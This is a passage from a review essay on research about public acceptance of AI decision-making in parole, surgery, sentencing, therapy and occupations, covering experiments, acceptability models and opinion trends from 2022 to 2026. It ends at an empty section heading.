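In Bigman and Gray's parole study, a randomly chosen rating of the human decision-makers would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the machine about 87 times in 100. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for bail, perhaps because they described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. Bigman and Gray compared a committee of legal and mental health experts with a supercomputer that various agencies used for calculations and decisions, so participants had reason to think the committee knew more about parole.

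People preferred the human even when they knew the surgery had succeeded. Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion doesn't come from expecting machines to make worse decisions. But one success is little evidence of how often a machine is right, so participants may still have expected it to make more mistakes in other cases.

Participants also rated the decision maker's ability to think (for example, to plan) and to feel (for example, pain or fear). The parole computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. In a mediation analysis like that of Chen and colleagues, the ratings of thinking accounted for about half of the parole gap and the ratings of feeling for about a tenth.

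Feeling mattered more than thinking in two other studies, on the failed surgery and the drone strike. But both stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have drawn attention to its lack of feelings. When Bigman and Gray left out this description, thinking and feeling mattered about equally for the drone strike, and only thinking mattered significantly for the successful surgery. Their results are therefore better evidence that people doubt machines can think through a moral decision than that people want the decision maker to have feelings.

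Bigman and Gray also tried to make a machine seem compassionate. They played 240 participants a recording of the medical computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. Participants rated the expressive version as more able to feel (1.95 versus 1.14), but not as significantly more permissible (2.43 versus 2.29). The researchers suggest that an emotional machine may have unsettled people. Even the expressive version got a low rating for feeling, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a machine they believed was compassionate.

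The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes research by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. If so, people judge a machine's moral choice by what it decides as well as by whether it has a mind.

### Accuracy

A decision is accurate if it matches the right answer, where there is one to check it against. The performance-based objection about accuracy is that a wrong decision can harm someone's health or take away their freedom, and that one flawed system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital or court that uses it.

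In the survey by Lubars and Tan, trust in the AI's ability to do the task reliably was the best predictor of how much control people would give it. The correlation was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Trust that the AI would act in line with their values was almost as good a predictor. People wanted less AI control over tasks they thought required social skills or creativity. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favored AI-only control.

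Like those in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, these correlations can't show whether trust comes first. In an experiment that varied accuracy, Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide on the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent, 72 percent chose the computer.

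The effect disappeared when other participants read about only one decision maker and rated how permissible it was for it to make the decision. A success rate of 95 percent instead of 75 percent did not significantly change their ratings, even though they had read that doctors average 75 percent. People may choose the more accurate option when they compare two, yet still feel that a machine shouldn't be making the decision.

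Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. People consider data analysis and giving directions objective, and trust algorithms more than human experts to do them. They prefer human experts for hiring and for recommending romantic partners. The paper reports more than 1,400 participants in its laboratory studies and more than 56,000 in its field studies.

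One field experiment in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* used four Facebook ads offering financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked about equally often on the two ads for financial advice, but significantly less often on the algorithm's ad for dating advice than on the human's. The experiment measured real behavior, but clicking on an ad commits nobody to anything, and at most about 2 percent of people clicked on any of the four.

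In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues described the task of predicting a stock index in two ways. Participants relied on the algorithm less when they read that feelings and intuition drive stock prices than when they read that numerical indicators do. Telling participants that algorithms can make art and understand emotions eliminated this difference, raising reliance in the feelings version from 0.22 to about 0.4 on the researchers' measure.

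Beliefs about what algorithms can do therefore affect how much people rely on them, at least for a stock forecast. The compassionate medical computer may have failed to persuade people because they had to believe it had emotions, whereas Castelo's participants only had to believe that algorithms could understand emotions. The higher stakes of a child's surgery may also explain the difference.

The distinction between objective and subjective tasks could explain why people resist AI more in sentencing than in reading scans, but it doesn't always predict aversion. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. The experiment doesn't directly replicate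 Castelo's work, because people who can read an answer have less need to guess how good its source is.

### Five beliefs that predict acceptability

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, is the widest test of which beliefs predict acceptance. It was also released as *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*. The researchers recruited 589 Americans online, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant considered 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI, ticked which of five descriptions applied to each, and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen these five descriptions from twelve candidates because they predicted acceptability best in a pilot study.

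The table shows how much the predicted rating changes when we go from nobody ticking a description to everyone ticking it, with the other four descriptions held constant. Each column covers 40 uses. The remaining 20 items were about how people treat AI, such as thanking it or lying to it.

| Description | Personal uses | Uses by organizations |
|---|---|---|
| It is risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| It creates benefit to someone | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
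| It is dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| It is unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| It reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

For uses by organizations, the prediction starts at 5.92, the rating expected if nobody ticked anything. Take an AI that determines criminal sentences without human review. Ninety-one percent of participants considered it risky, 20 percent beneficial, 39 percent dishonest and 50 percent unnatural, and 62 percent thought it reduced accountability. The predicted rating is

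5.92 − 1.64 × 0.91 + 1.05 × 0.20 − 2.27 × 0.39 − 2.62 × 0.50 − 0.99 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83.

The actual average was 1.85. The next table gives the same information for several uses by organizations.

| What AI does | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
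| Determines criminal sentences, no human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Performs surgery, no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |
| Drafts new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 65% |
| Makes hiring decisions, no human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Determines eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
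| Manages salary payments | 4.22 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 26% | 60% |

About as many people thought AI reduced accountability in paying salaries as in sentencing criminals. Concern about accountability may therefore contribute to a general reluctance to let organizations use AI, but it does little to explain why people object to AI more in sentencing than in payroll. Differences in perceived risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness explain more of that gap.

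People can also reject two uses about equally for different reasons. A romantic relationship with an AI robot, at 1.89, was almost as unacceptable as AI sentencing. Only 42 percent considered the relationship risky, but 97 percent considered it unnatural.

To check the model, Eriksson and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to 99 of the items and predicted the one left out. The predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 70 percent for predictions using only risk and benefit. Each average combines about 70 people's answers, and, as with trait matching, the model predicts averages much better than individual opinions.

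The 91 percent may also overstate how much the beliefs influence acceptability, because people who dislike a use may tick every bad description. Eriksson and colleagues therefore averaged the descriptions given by people who accepted a use with those given by people who rejected it, giving the two groups equal weight. With these measures, the model still accounted for 47 percent of the variation. The true figure could be higher, because few people accept the most unpopular uses, so the averages for that group are imprecise.

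People who disagreed about a use still tended to agree on how risky it was compared with other uses. They agreed much less on which uses benefit anyone. Showing who gains from an AI system might therefore persuade some opponents, though the survey can't test this.

The list contains neither dignity nor empathy. "Unnatural" might stand for either, or for an unexplained feeling that something is wrong. Eriksson and colleagues think it captures an intuitive reaction that "rational calculation" doesn't fully explain. If so, one of the best predictors in the model is close to being a measure of disapproval itself.

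### How people explain their answers

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 participants to each consider five possible AI systems, either in professional roles or for personal health. Participants said whether each system should be developed, explained why in their own words, and completed a sentence about what would change their mind.

About 38 percent thought an AI elementary school teacher should be developed, compared with 52 percent for an AI lawyer and 83 percent for an AI that provides computer support. These percentages are converted from the average answers.

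The researchers sorted the explanations with an AI model and checked the results against human judgments of 100 answers. They distinguished cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, from rule-based reasons, which concern whether something is right in itself. Cost-benefit reasons were more common overall and appeared in 91 percent of the answers about computer support. Rule-based reasons were most common in answers about the teacher (30 percent) and the lawyer (22 percent). One participant thought "a human touch is 100% necessary" in teaching.

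People who gave rule-based reasons were roughly 23 percentage points less likely to want a system developed, holding other features of their answers constant. They were also more confident. Principles may make people firmer opponents, or people who are already firmly opposed may be more likely to express their view as a rule.

Fairness can be a reason for using AI as well as against it. Appeals to fairness were associated with more acceptance, and one participant thought an AI that interviews applicants for government support "might be less biased".

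Most people named something that would change their mind. Fifty-three percent of answers mentioned how well the system works, 42 percent mentioned its effects on society, and 32 percent mentioned how people would use it. An answer could mention more than one. For professional roles, effects on society were mentioned most often, in 51 percent of answers. For example, someone who supported an AI lawyer might oppose it if it put too many human lawyers out of work. Job losses aren't among the four reasons, and making the AI more accurate or empathetic wouldn't prevent them.

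Hardly anyone refused to name a condition. Mun and colleagues report that 0.02 percent did, but they probably meant 2 percent, since 0.02 percent is impossible with fewer than 1,000 answers. They had asked participants to complete a sentence ending in "if", however, so even people with fixed views may have supplied a condition.

### Are these objections justified or rationalized?

Some psychologists suspect that people first feel that using AI is wrong and then look for reasons. If so, answering an objection would only lead people to find another.

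The main evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, who asked people about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. In their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers call this insensitivity to consequences the hallmark of moral conviction. In an earlier abstract of the paper, they reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in every case except chatbots.

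The researchers also found that a single attitude best explained people's answers about all four uses of AI. People who condemned AI art tended to condemn AI legal tools too, although the two have different risks. In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*, Inzlicht argues that practical worries can't explain why people resist AI in such different uses, even after they see that it works.

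One reply is that refusing to weigh benefits can be reasonable. Someone might oppose punishing innocent people even if doing so reduced crime, and few people would call her opposition a rationalization. According to Inzlicht's introduction to a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people moralize.

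A general attitude to AI also can't explain why people distinguish so sharply between its uses. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, differences between uses accounted for 37 percent of the variation in individual ratings. People can differ in how much they dislike AI overall while nearly all of them consider AI sentencing worse than AI payroll. A plausible explanation for this shared ranking is the risks people perceive in each use, whatever their general attitude.

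The conditions people set seem to support the view that their reasons are sincere. Defenders of the rationalization view can answer that naming a condition is easy, and that the real test is whether people change their minds once it is met. Many do when the condition is accuracy, as the choices between a doctor and a computer and between two drones show. Meeting the conditions of accountability and empathy hasn't been shown to change people's minds, but the attempts to meet them were weak, using a single sentence about responsible officers and a recording of an emotional computer.

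Self-interest can also lie behind a stated reason. One participant in the survey by Mun and colleagues opposed AI telemarketers as "a threat to my job security", and others with the same motive may have written about human contact instead. Castelo is a co-author of a 2026 paper titled *Consumers with Weaker Applications Are Less Receptive to Algorithmic Evaluation*. Weak applicants may object to an algorithm because they hope a human will make an exception for them. (Those in the Philippines didn't avoid the AI interviewer, but a human still evaluated them.)

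How people arrive at an objection doesn't determine whether it is sound. A defendant who instinctively dislikes AI judges may still be right that nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful sentence. That depends on who is legally liable and what an appeal court can overturn, which a survey of his motives can't establish.

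## Would people change their minds if AI did the job better?

Many people say they would. When Americans in a survey imagined AI that outperformed human workers and cost less, the share of occupations that a majority would automate rose from 30 to 58 percent. For about one occupation in eight, including clergy and childcare workers, respondents on average thought it was wrong to use AI, however well it performed. It is harder to tell whether they would keep that view if a better AI arrived.

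A better AI should remove objections based on performance but not those based on principle, so whether people would change their minds shows which kind of objection they hold. Researchers can ask people to imagine a better AI, give them performance figures and see what they choose, or let them experience a better AI. These methods give different impressions of how firm people's principles are.

### The same occupation rated twice

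In October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School released *Performance or Principle*, a survey of 2,357 American adults that covers 940 occupations. Each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations after reading the official title and a standard description of each. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, describe the two ratings:

1. With AI's current capabilities in mind, participants rated whether AI should assist workers with the core tasks of the job and whether it should fully automate those tasks.
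2. They then imagined AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost, and rated their support again.

A majority supported automating 282 of the occupations (30 percent) in the first rating and 548 (58 percent) in the second. The margins of error are about 3 points, so the increase is not due to chance.

The Poznań University of Economics and Business study *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents supported AI assistance. The study's other headline figures count occupations, so this one may mean that a majority accepts AI assistance in about 95 percent of occupations.

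The near doubling in support for automation also counts occupations with majority support, not individual supporters. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation. If 12 of 25 people would automate a job today and 13 would with better AI, the job gains majority support although only one person changed their mind. A small shift in opinion could therefore produce majorities for automating many occupations if support was already close to half. A sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the survey describes the labor market as a whole much better than any single job.

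Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance to AI comes from doubts about its performance. Their figures don't fully support "most". At first, 70 percent of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When people imagined a better and cheaper AI, that share fell by two fifths, to 42 percent. Support may also have risen in the remaining occupations without reaching half.

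### The occupations that stay off limits

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in an occupation is inherently wrong however well it performs. Economists and sociologists use the term for trades such as organ sales, which many societies forbid even between willing buyers and sellers. Participants answered seven items, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines" and one about whether they would feel betrayed if they found out that AI was being used in the job. The seven answers were averaged into a score from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists average scores for ten occupations.

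| Occupations with high scores | Average repugnance | Occupations with low scores | Average repugnance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

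An occupation counts as morally repugnant to automate if the 95 percent confidence interval for its average rating lies entirely above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Using AI counts as morally permissible if the interval lies entirely below 4, and people count as ambivalent if the interval includes 4. About 12 percent of the occupations, or some 113, were in the repugnant group.

As an example of the rule, suppose 25 people each rated transportation planners and clergy, and the scores for each occupation had a standard deviation of 1.5. The interval for each is then about the average plus or minus 0.59 (1.96 × 1.5/√25).

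For transportation planners, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.0, well below the midpoint. A participant might, for example, oppose automating the job today because she doubts that software can predict how a new bus lane will affect traffic. For the second rating, she is told to assume that it predicts this better than a planner does, so her objection no longer applies. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, transportation planning is one of the occupations where resistance faded most clearly.

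For clergy, the interval runs from about 5.3 to 6.5. The same participant might agree that an AI could write better sermons and remember every parishioner's troubles, but still want a human at her father's deathbed.

The number of occupations classed as repugnant depends partly on how many people rate each one. For the same spread of scores, an occupation needs an average above about 4.6 to be classed as repugnant with 25 raters, but only above about 4.3 with 100. A larger survey would probably move some ambivalent occupations into the repugnant group and others into the permissible one.

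The Harvard institute thinks the off-limits occupations share caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership, which doesn't describe athletes well. The Polish university, which also lists artists and funeral directors, suggests that some work can't be reduced to its result. That fits athletes better, since a robot that outran every sprinter would not improve the race, but it fits administrative law judges less well, because people who appear before them presumably care a great deal about the result.

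Public resistance to AI protects some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. They warn that this resistance could increase economic and racial inequality, even though it partly reduces inequality between men and women.

### What a "better" AI assumes

An AI that outperforms a file clerk, by finding documents faster and misplacing fewer of them, is easier to imagine than one that outperforms a priest. Someone who believes that only an ordained human can give absolution can't picture an AI that does it better, and may answer the question that assumes this with an ordinary chatbot in mind. A therapist's patient who thinks that being understood requires another person has a similar difficulty. If their answers don't change, the reason might be a principle or a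 failure to accept the premise.

Other participants may drop an objection that they would still have if the AI wronged someone. For example, a participant who worries that nobody would answer for an AI's mistakes might stop objecting because an AI that outperforms humans seems unlikely to make many. The second question also describes the AI as cheaper, so the rise in support could come partly from people who expect lower prices. And because everyone rated current AI first, participants could easily guess which difference interested the researchers.

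Some objections that aren't moral convictions persist even when AI improves. People who oppose AI accountants because human accountants would lose their jobs have more to worry about as the AI gets better. Their objection is principle-based in the sense that it remains however well AI does the job, but generous support for the accountants might resolve it. A scale that measures whether people think using AI is inherently wrong would probably miss this concern. The concern may help explain why, in at least 30 percent of occupations, better AI did not get majority support even though people did not clearly consider it repugnant.

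Participants may also have understood "off-limits to machines" less strictly than it sounds. If a majority accepts AI assistance in about 95 percent of occupations, it accepts assistance in at least half of the off-limits ones. Many people who agreed with the statement were probably thinking of a machine that replaces the worker. The item about betrayal also implies secrecy, since people who "found out" about the AI had not been told. A parent might feel betrayed by a nursery that used AI secretly but accept one that asked permission.

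A single rating per occupation doesn't show how views differ between its tasks. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. Participants often accepted AI for one task and rejected it for a similar one. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Likewise, a congregation could object to an AI hearing confessions but accept it keeping the parish accounts.

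A survey by Eriksson and colleagues, reported in the preprint *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, provides a partial check because respondents rated particular uses of AI and gave their reasons against them. They gave similarly low ratings to relying on AI for medical advice without a professional (2.98 out of 7) and to having a robot care for an elderly parent (2.82). But 88 percent considered the medical advice risky and only 23 percent considered it unnatural, while 68 percent considered the robot risky and 55 percent considered it unnatural. Making AI safer would address the main complaint about medical advice, but a safe robot caregiver might still seem unnatural. This supports Friis and Riley's finding that objections to AI in caregiving are about more than performance.

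### Choosing a judge by the numbers

People seem less attached to human decision-makers when they see how well each one performs. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested this with 9,030 American adults in 2022. Half considered whether to hold defendants in jail before trial, and the others considered bank loans. About a third of participants compared a human with an algorithm in ten pairs, each time choosing which should make the decisions. For pretrial release, they saw three randomly varied figures for each:

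- the percentage of defendants who commit a crime after being mistakenly released
- the percentage of low-risk White defendants mistakenly held in jail
- the percentage of low-risk minority defendants mistakenly held in jail

The human and the algorithm performed equally well on average. Participants chose the human judge over the algorithm about 54 percent of the time. For loans, they chose the human about 52 percent of the time.

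Bansak and Paulson calculate that a majority would choose the algorithm for pretrial release if the crime rate under it were 8 percentage points lower than under an otherwise identical judge. An advantage of 3 or 4 points may be enough, because the algorithm needs only about 4 percentage points more of the choices to reach half, and each point off the crime rate raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 1.1 points. As with drones and medical diagnosis, information about performance changed many people's choices.

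People's beliefs about real courts also mattered. Forty percent of participants thought judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63 percent of the time. The third who thought algorithms were better on both counts chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. These beliefs shouldn't have mattered if everyone had accepted the figures they were shown. Some participants may have doubted the figures, while others may have disliked algorithms for another reason and assumed they perform badly.

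People's stated priorities did not reliably predict their choices. When asked directly, 26 percent ranked equal error rates for White and minority defendants first, and 20 percent ranked low error rates first. Yet in their choices, participants gave equality the least weight. They valued removing a 20-point racial gap in mistaken detentions about as much as lowering both groups' rates by 3 points. Participants had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its influence, but those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

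These results contrast with the Global Dialogues survey, in which most people ruled out AI sentencing even if it was more accurate. Sentencing involves blame as well as prediction, which could explain part of the difference. The method probably matters too, because Bansak and Paulson's participants had to choose one of two decision-makers and could not ask for a judge who consults an algorithm. Showing people a table of error rates also encourages them to choose based on accuracy. Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment also suggests that accuracy matters more when people compare a human and a machine directly.

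In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Opponents had spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The vote shows that people can reject a promised improvement if they don't believe in it. It is weaker evidence that people object to algorithms on principle, because some voters may simply have wanted to keep cash bail.

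### Comfort from a better AI

Therapists are on the off-limits list, and emotional support is one of the few areas where people in experiments have experienced AI that seems to do better than humans. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments, with 556 participants, that compared written replies to people's personal experiences. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected humans, even when they knew who had written them. They also rated the AI's replies higher than those of trained crisis responders.

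Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as a father's sudden death, picked a deck of cards marked "human" or "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. They did this 16 or 20 times. In the fourth, 148 people described six experiences of their own, chose who should respond to each, and later received up to two replies.

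Participants chose the human between 57 and 62 percent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them. On a seven-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy when undergraduates had written the human replies, but only 0.18 points higher when the human replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for their quality.

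The preference for a human doesn't depend only on expecting worse replies from AI. Participants in the first three studies read a reply after every choice and had many chances to switch, yet on average they still favored the human. But the preference was mild, and about 97 percent of these participants picked the AI at least once. Few of them seem to have held a firm principle against comfort from machines, although some may have picked the AI out of curiosity.

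Therapy also involves much more than a short message from a stranger. The AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic than good human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer, and both presumably matter more over months of treatment. The experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. A newer model might write better replies, but people who want to matter to another person would still have reason to choose the human.

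### Convictions that cost something

Opponents of AI seem to act on their views. According to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI one standard deviation more used it 42 percent less, even when it would have benefited them. The researchers measured these attitudes up to 573 days before the behavior, which makes it less likely that people invent a principle to suit a survey. But choosing not to use a chatbot is different from refusing a better AI judge or carer for everybody, and some opponents may have expected the chatbot to be useless.

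Favorable attitudes predict use less reliably. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations, whereas most of Friis and Riley's participants judged other people's jobs. Workers welcomed automation of some tasks, particularly when it would free time for more valuable work. Yet the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26 percent of the chatbot Claude's use around the start of 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people or offer little access to AI, so the low usage doesn't show that the workers were insincere.

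An experiment registered in May 2026 measures how much improvement people demand before they accept AI. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, planned to survey about 1,500 Americans about AI judges or autonomous weapons, with or without human oversight. Participants first choose between the human system and the AI system when both produce the same results. The AI then improves by 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and by up to 100 percent for those who still refuse. The researchers call people who refuse every offer "never-switchers". Unlike a single question about "better" AI, this design can distinguish people who want a small improvement from people whom no improvement would persuade.

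Chan and Kurtis also let participants raise or cut a $100 donation to an organization that opposes AI in the role they considered. Doubling the donation costs a participant a 75-cent bonus, but the researchers carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant, so almost everyone can express a conviction for free.

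## Have preferences changed as more people use AI?

Surveys that repeat the same questions about particular uses of AI have mostly found that people have become more cautious, although far more of them now use it. Support for San Francisco's driverless taxis, the clearest exception, rose by more than 20 points in two years. It is hard to tell how using AI affects people's views, because most surveys question different people each time and people who take up AI tend to like it already.

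### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two waves of the Swiss survey. Baumann and colleagues questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups chose what they thought was the best way to make each of the same seven decisions, and the table shows the averages of their answers.

| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
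|---|---|---|
| AI-only decision | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human final decision, with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human-only decision | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than 7 points. Support for letting AI decide while a human checks fell by about 4 points, the only other clear change. Two thirds of answers in 2023 still combined AI with a human, so most Swiss people had not turned against AI assistance.

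Strong opposition also grew in people's ratings of how acceptable an AI decision would be. "Not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent of answers and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13 to 10 percent, while the milder answers hardly changed.

People wanted significantly more human control over five of the seven decisions. The table shows some of the changes. Human control is scored from 1 (AI-only decision) to 4 (human-only decision), and acceptability from 1 to 5. The acceptability figures are midpoints between the men's and women's averages.

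| Decision | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an insurance premium | Human control | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Granting a loan | Human control | 2.55 | 2.81 |
| Diagnosing a patient | Acceptability | 2.76 | 2.56 |
| Ending a therapy | Acceptability | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | Want AI to decide and a human to check | 17.7% | 20.1% |

Insurance and loans each moved a quarter of a step up the scale, so the change extended beyond matters of life and liberty. Support for supervised AI grew only for hiring, and only slightly. Many more people than before said AI was not acceptable at all for detecting fake news, even though they accept AI more readily for that task. For releasing prisoners, fewer people than before wanted a human to decide with AI advice.

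In the caption of their main chart, Baumann and colleagues report that AI became significantly less acceptable for four decisions, but in their text they report five. One decision is presumably close to the threshold for statistical significance. The discrepancy matters little, because the share of people who found AI "definitely acceptable" fell for all seven decisions.

Views changed much more in some groups than in others. For medical diagnosis, average acceptability fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with compulsory schooling or basic vocational training, but hardly changed among university graduates (2.97 to 2.92). The share of people who wanted a human-only decision on ending a therapy rose from 30 to 56 percent among French speakers, but only from 28 to 32 percent among German speakers.

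These results don't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. The researchers questioned different people in each wave, so they can't tell who changed their views, or whether people who had tried ChatGPT changed theirs more than others did. The two samples may also have differed in ways that weighting can't correct, such as how much the volunteers liked technology. Even with identical samples, anything else that happened between early 2022 and mid-2023 could be the cause, and there was no similar country without ChatGPT for comparison.

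French and German speakers got ChatGPT at the same time, so its release alone can't explain why their opinions diverged. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news media in the two languages presented AI differently. Swiss coverage of AI roughly tripled during the boom, and much of it may have concerned chatbots' errors and biases. But *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, a survey that followed opinion over time, found that exposure to news did not influence how people saw ChatGPT's effect on society. This weakens the media explanation but doesn't refute it, because news could still influence people's views on who should end a patient's therapy.

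### Particular uses of AI in Britain and the United States

Britons also became more concerned about particular uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 that repeated a 2022–23 survey's questions about six uses. It drew respondents from a panel recruited at random, so its sample is better than the Swiss one. People saw about as much benefit in most uses as before, but their concern had grown. In the first survey, benefits outweighed concerns for every use except driverless cars. By late 2024 this was true only of assessing cancer risk, predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and recognizing faces for the police.

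The share of people concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44 to 59 percent. Bad experiences with such systems can't explain much of this rise, because only 18 percent of respondents had heard of them. Many may have been judging the idea by other kinds of AI they had used or read about. The share who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI also rose, from 62 to 72 percent.

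On average, Americans' views on whether AI will improve patients' health have been stable since 2022, but Yam and colleagues found that younger and older adults had moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health outcomes rose from 29 to 45 percent. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by 8 points to 42 percent. The share expecting worse outcomes also rose by 12 points among Black adults and 11 points among Hispanic adults.

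People can think better of AI's abilities without becoming more willing to let it decide. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, compares how Americans rated AI against people in 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of the change was toward rating AI about as good as people, and hardly any was toward rating it better. Opinion did not change on AI's ability to recommend whom to hire.

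If people objected to AI doctors only because they thought AI performed poorly, the improved ratings should have reduced their resistance a little. Gallup's questions don't test this, because they are about how well AI does a task, not who should have the final say.

### The general mood

Answers to general questions about AI are easier to track over time, but they are weaker evidence of who people think should decide on a loan or a prison sentence. They have also moved in several directions.

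According to Gallup, 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023. The share fell to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, it rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, with only a small dip in 2024.

Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in the summer of 2026. Average confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent, but the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

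Average confidence was stable, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. A Republican administration took office between the two surveys, so some people's answers may partly reflect who was in power. Experience with AI tools is unlikely to explain the change, since there is no obvious reason why it would raise confidence among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

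Trust in the companies that make and use AI has hardly changed either. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in August 2024 and February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In both years, 8 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, and 59 percent had not too much or none.

Results from other polls differ on whether general attitudes toward AI are improving or worsening. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that views of AI had worsened as use increased. Just Capital (2026), which polls the public for business leaders, found growing confidence in AI's benefits for business and the economy. These findings can both be true, because people can expect AI to raise profits and still think it will harm their daily lives.

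Opinion can also change sharply on one question about AI but not another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March 2026 with one from June and July. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

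Unlike the Swiss researchers, the Annenberg center questioned mostly the same people twice. Among the 1,241 who answered both times, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, so a change of sample can't explain the rise. Individual answers also varied even when the average was stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. Some people had changed their minds in four months, or had no firm opinion to begin with.

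### What users and non-users think

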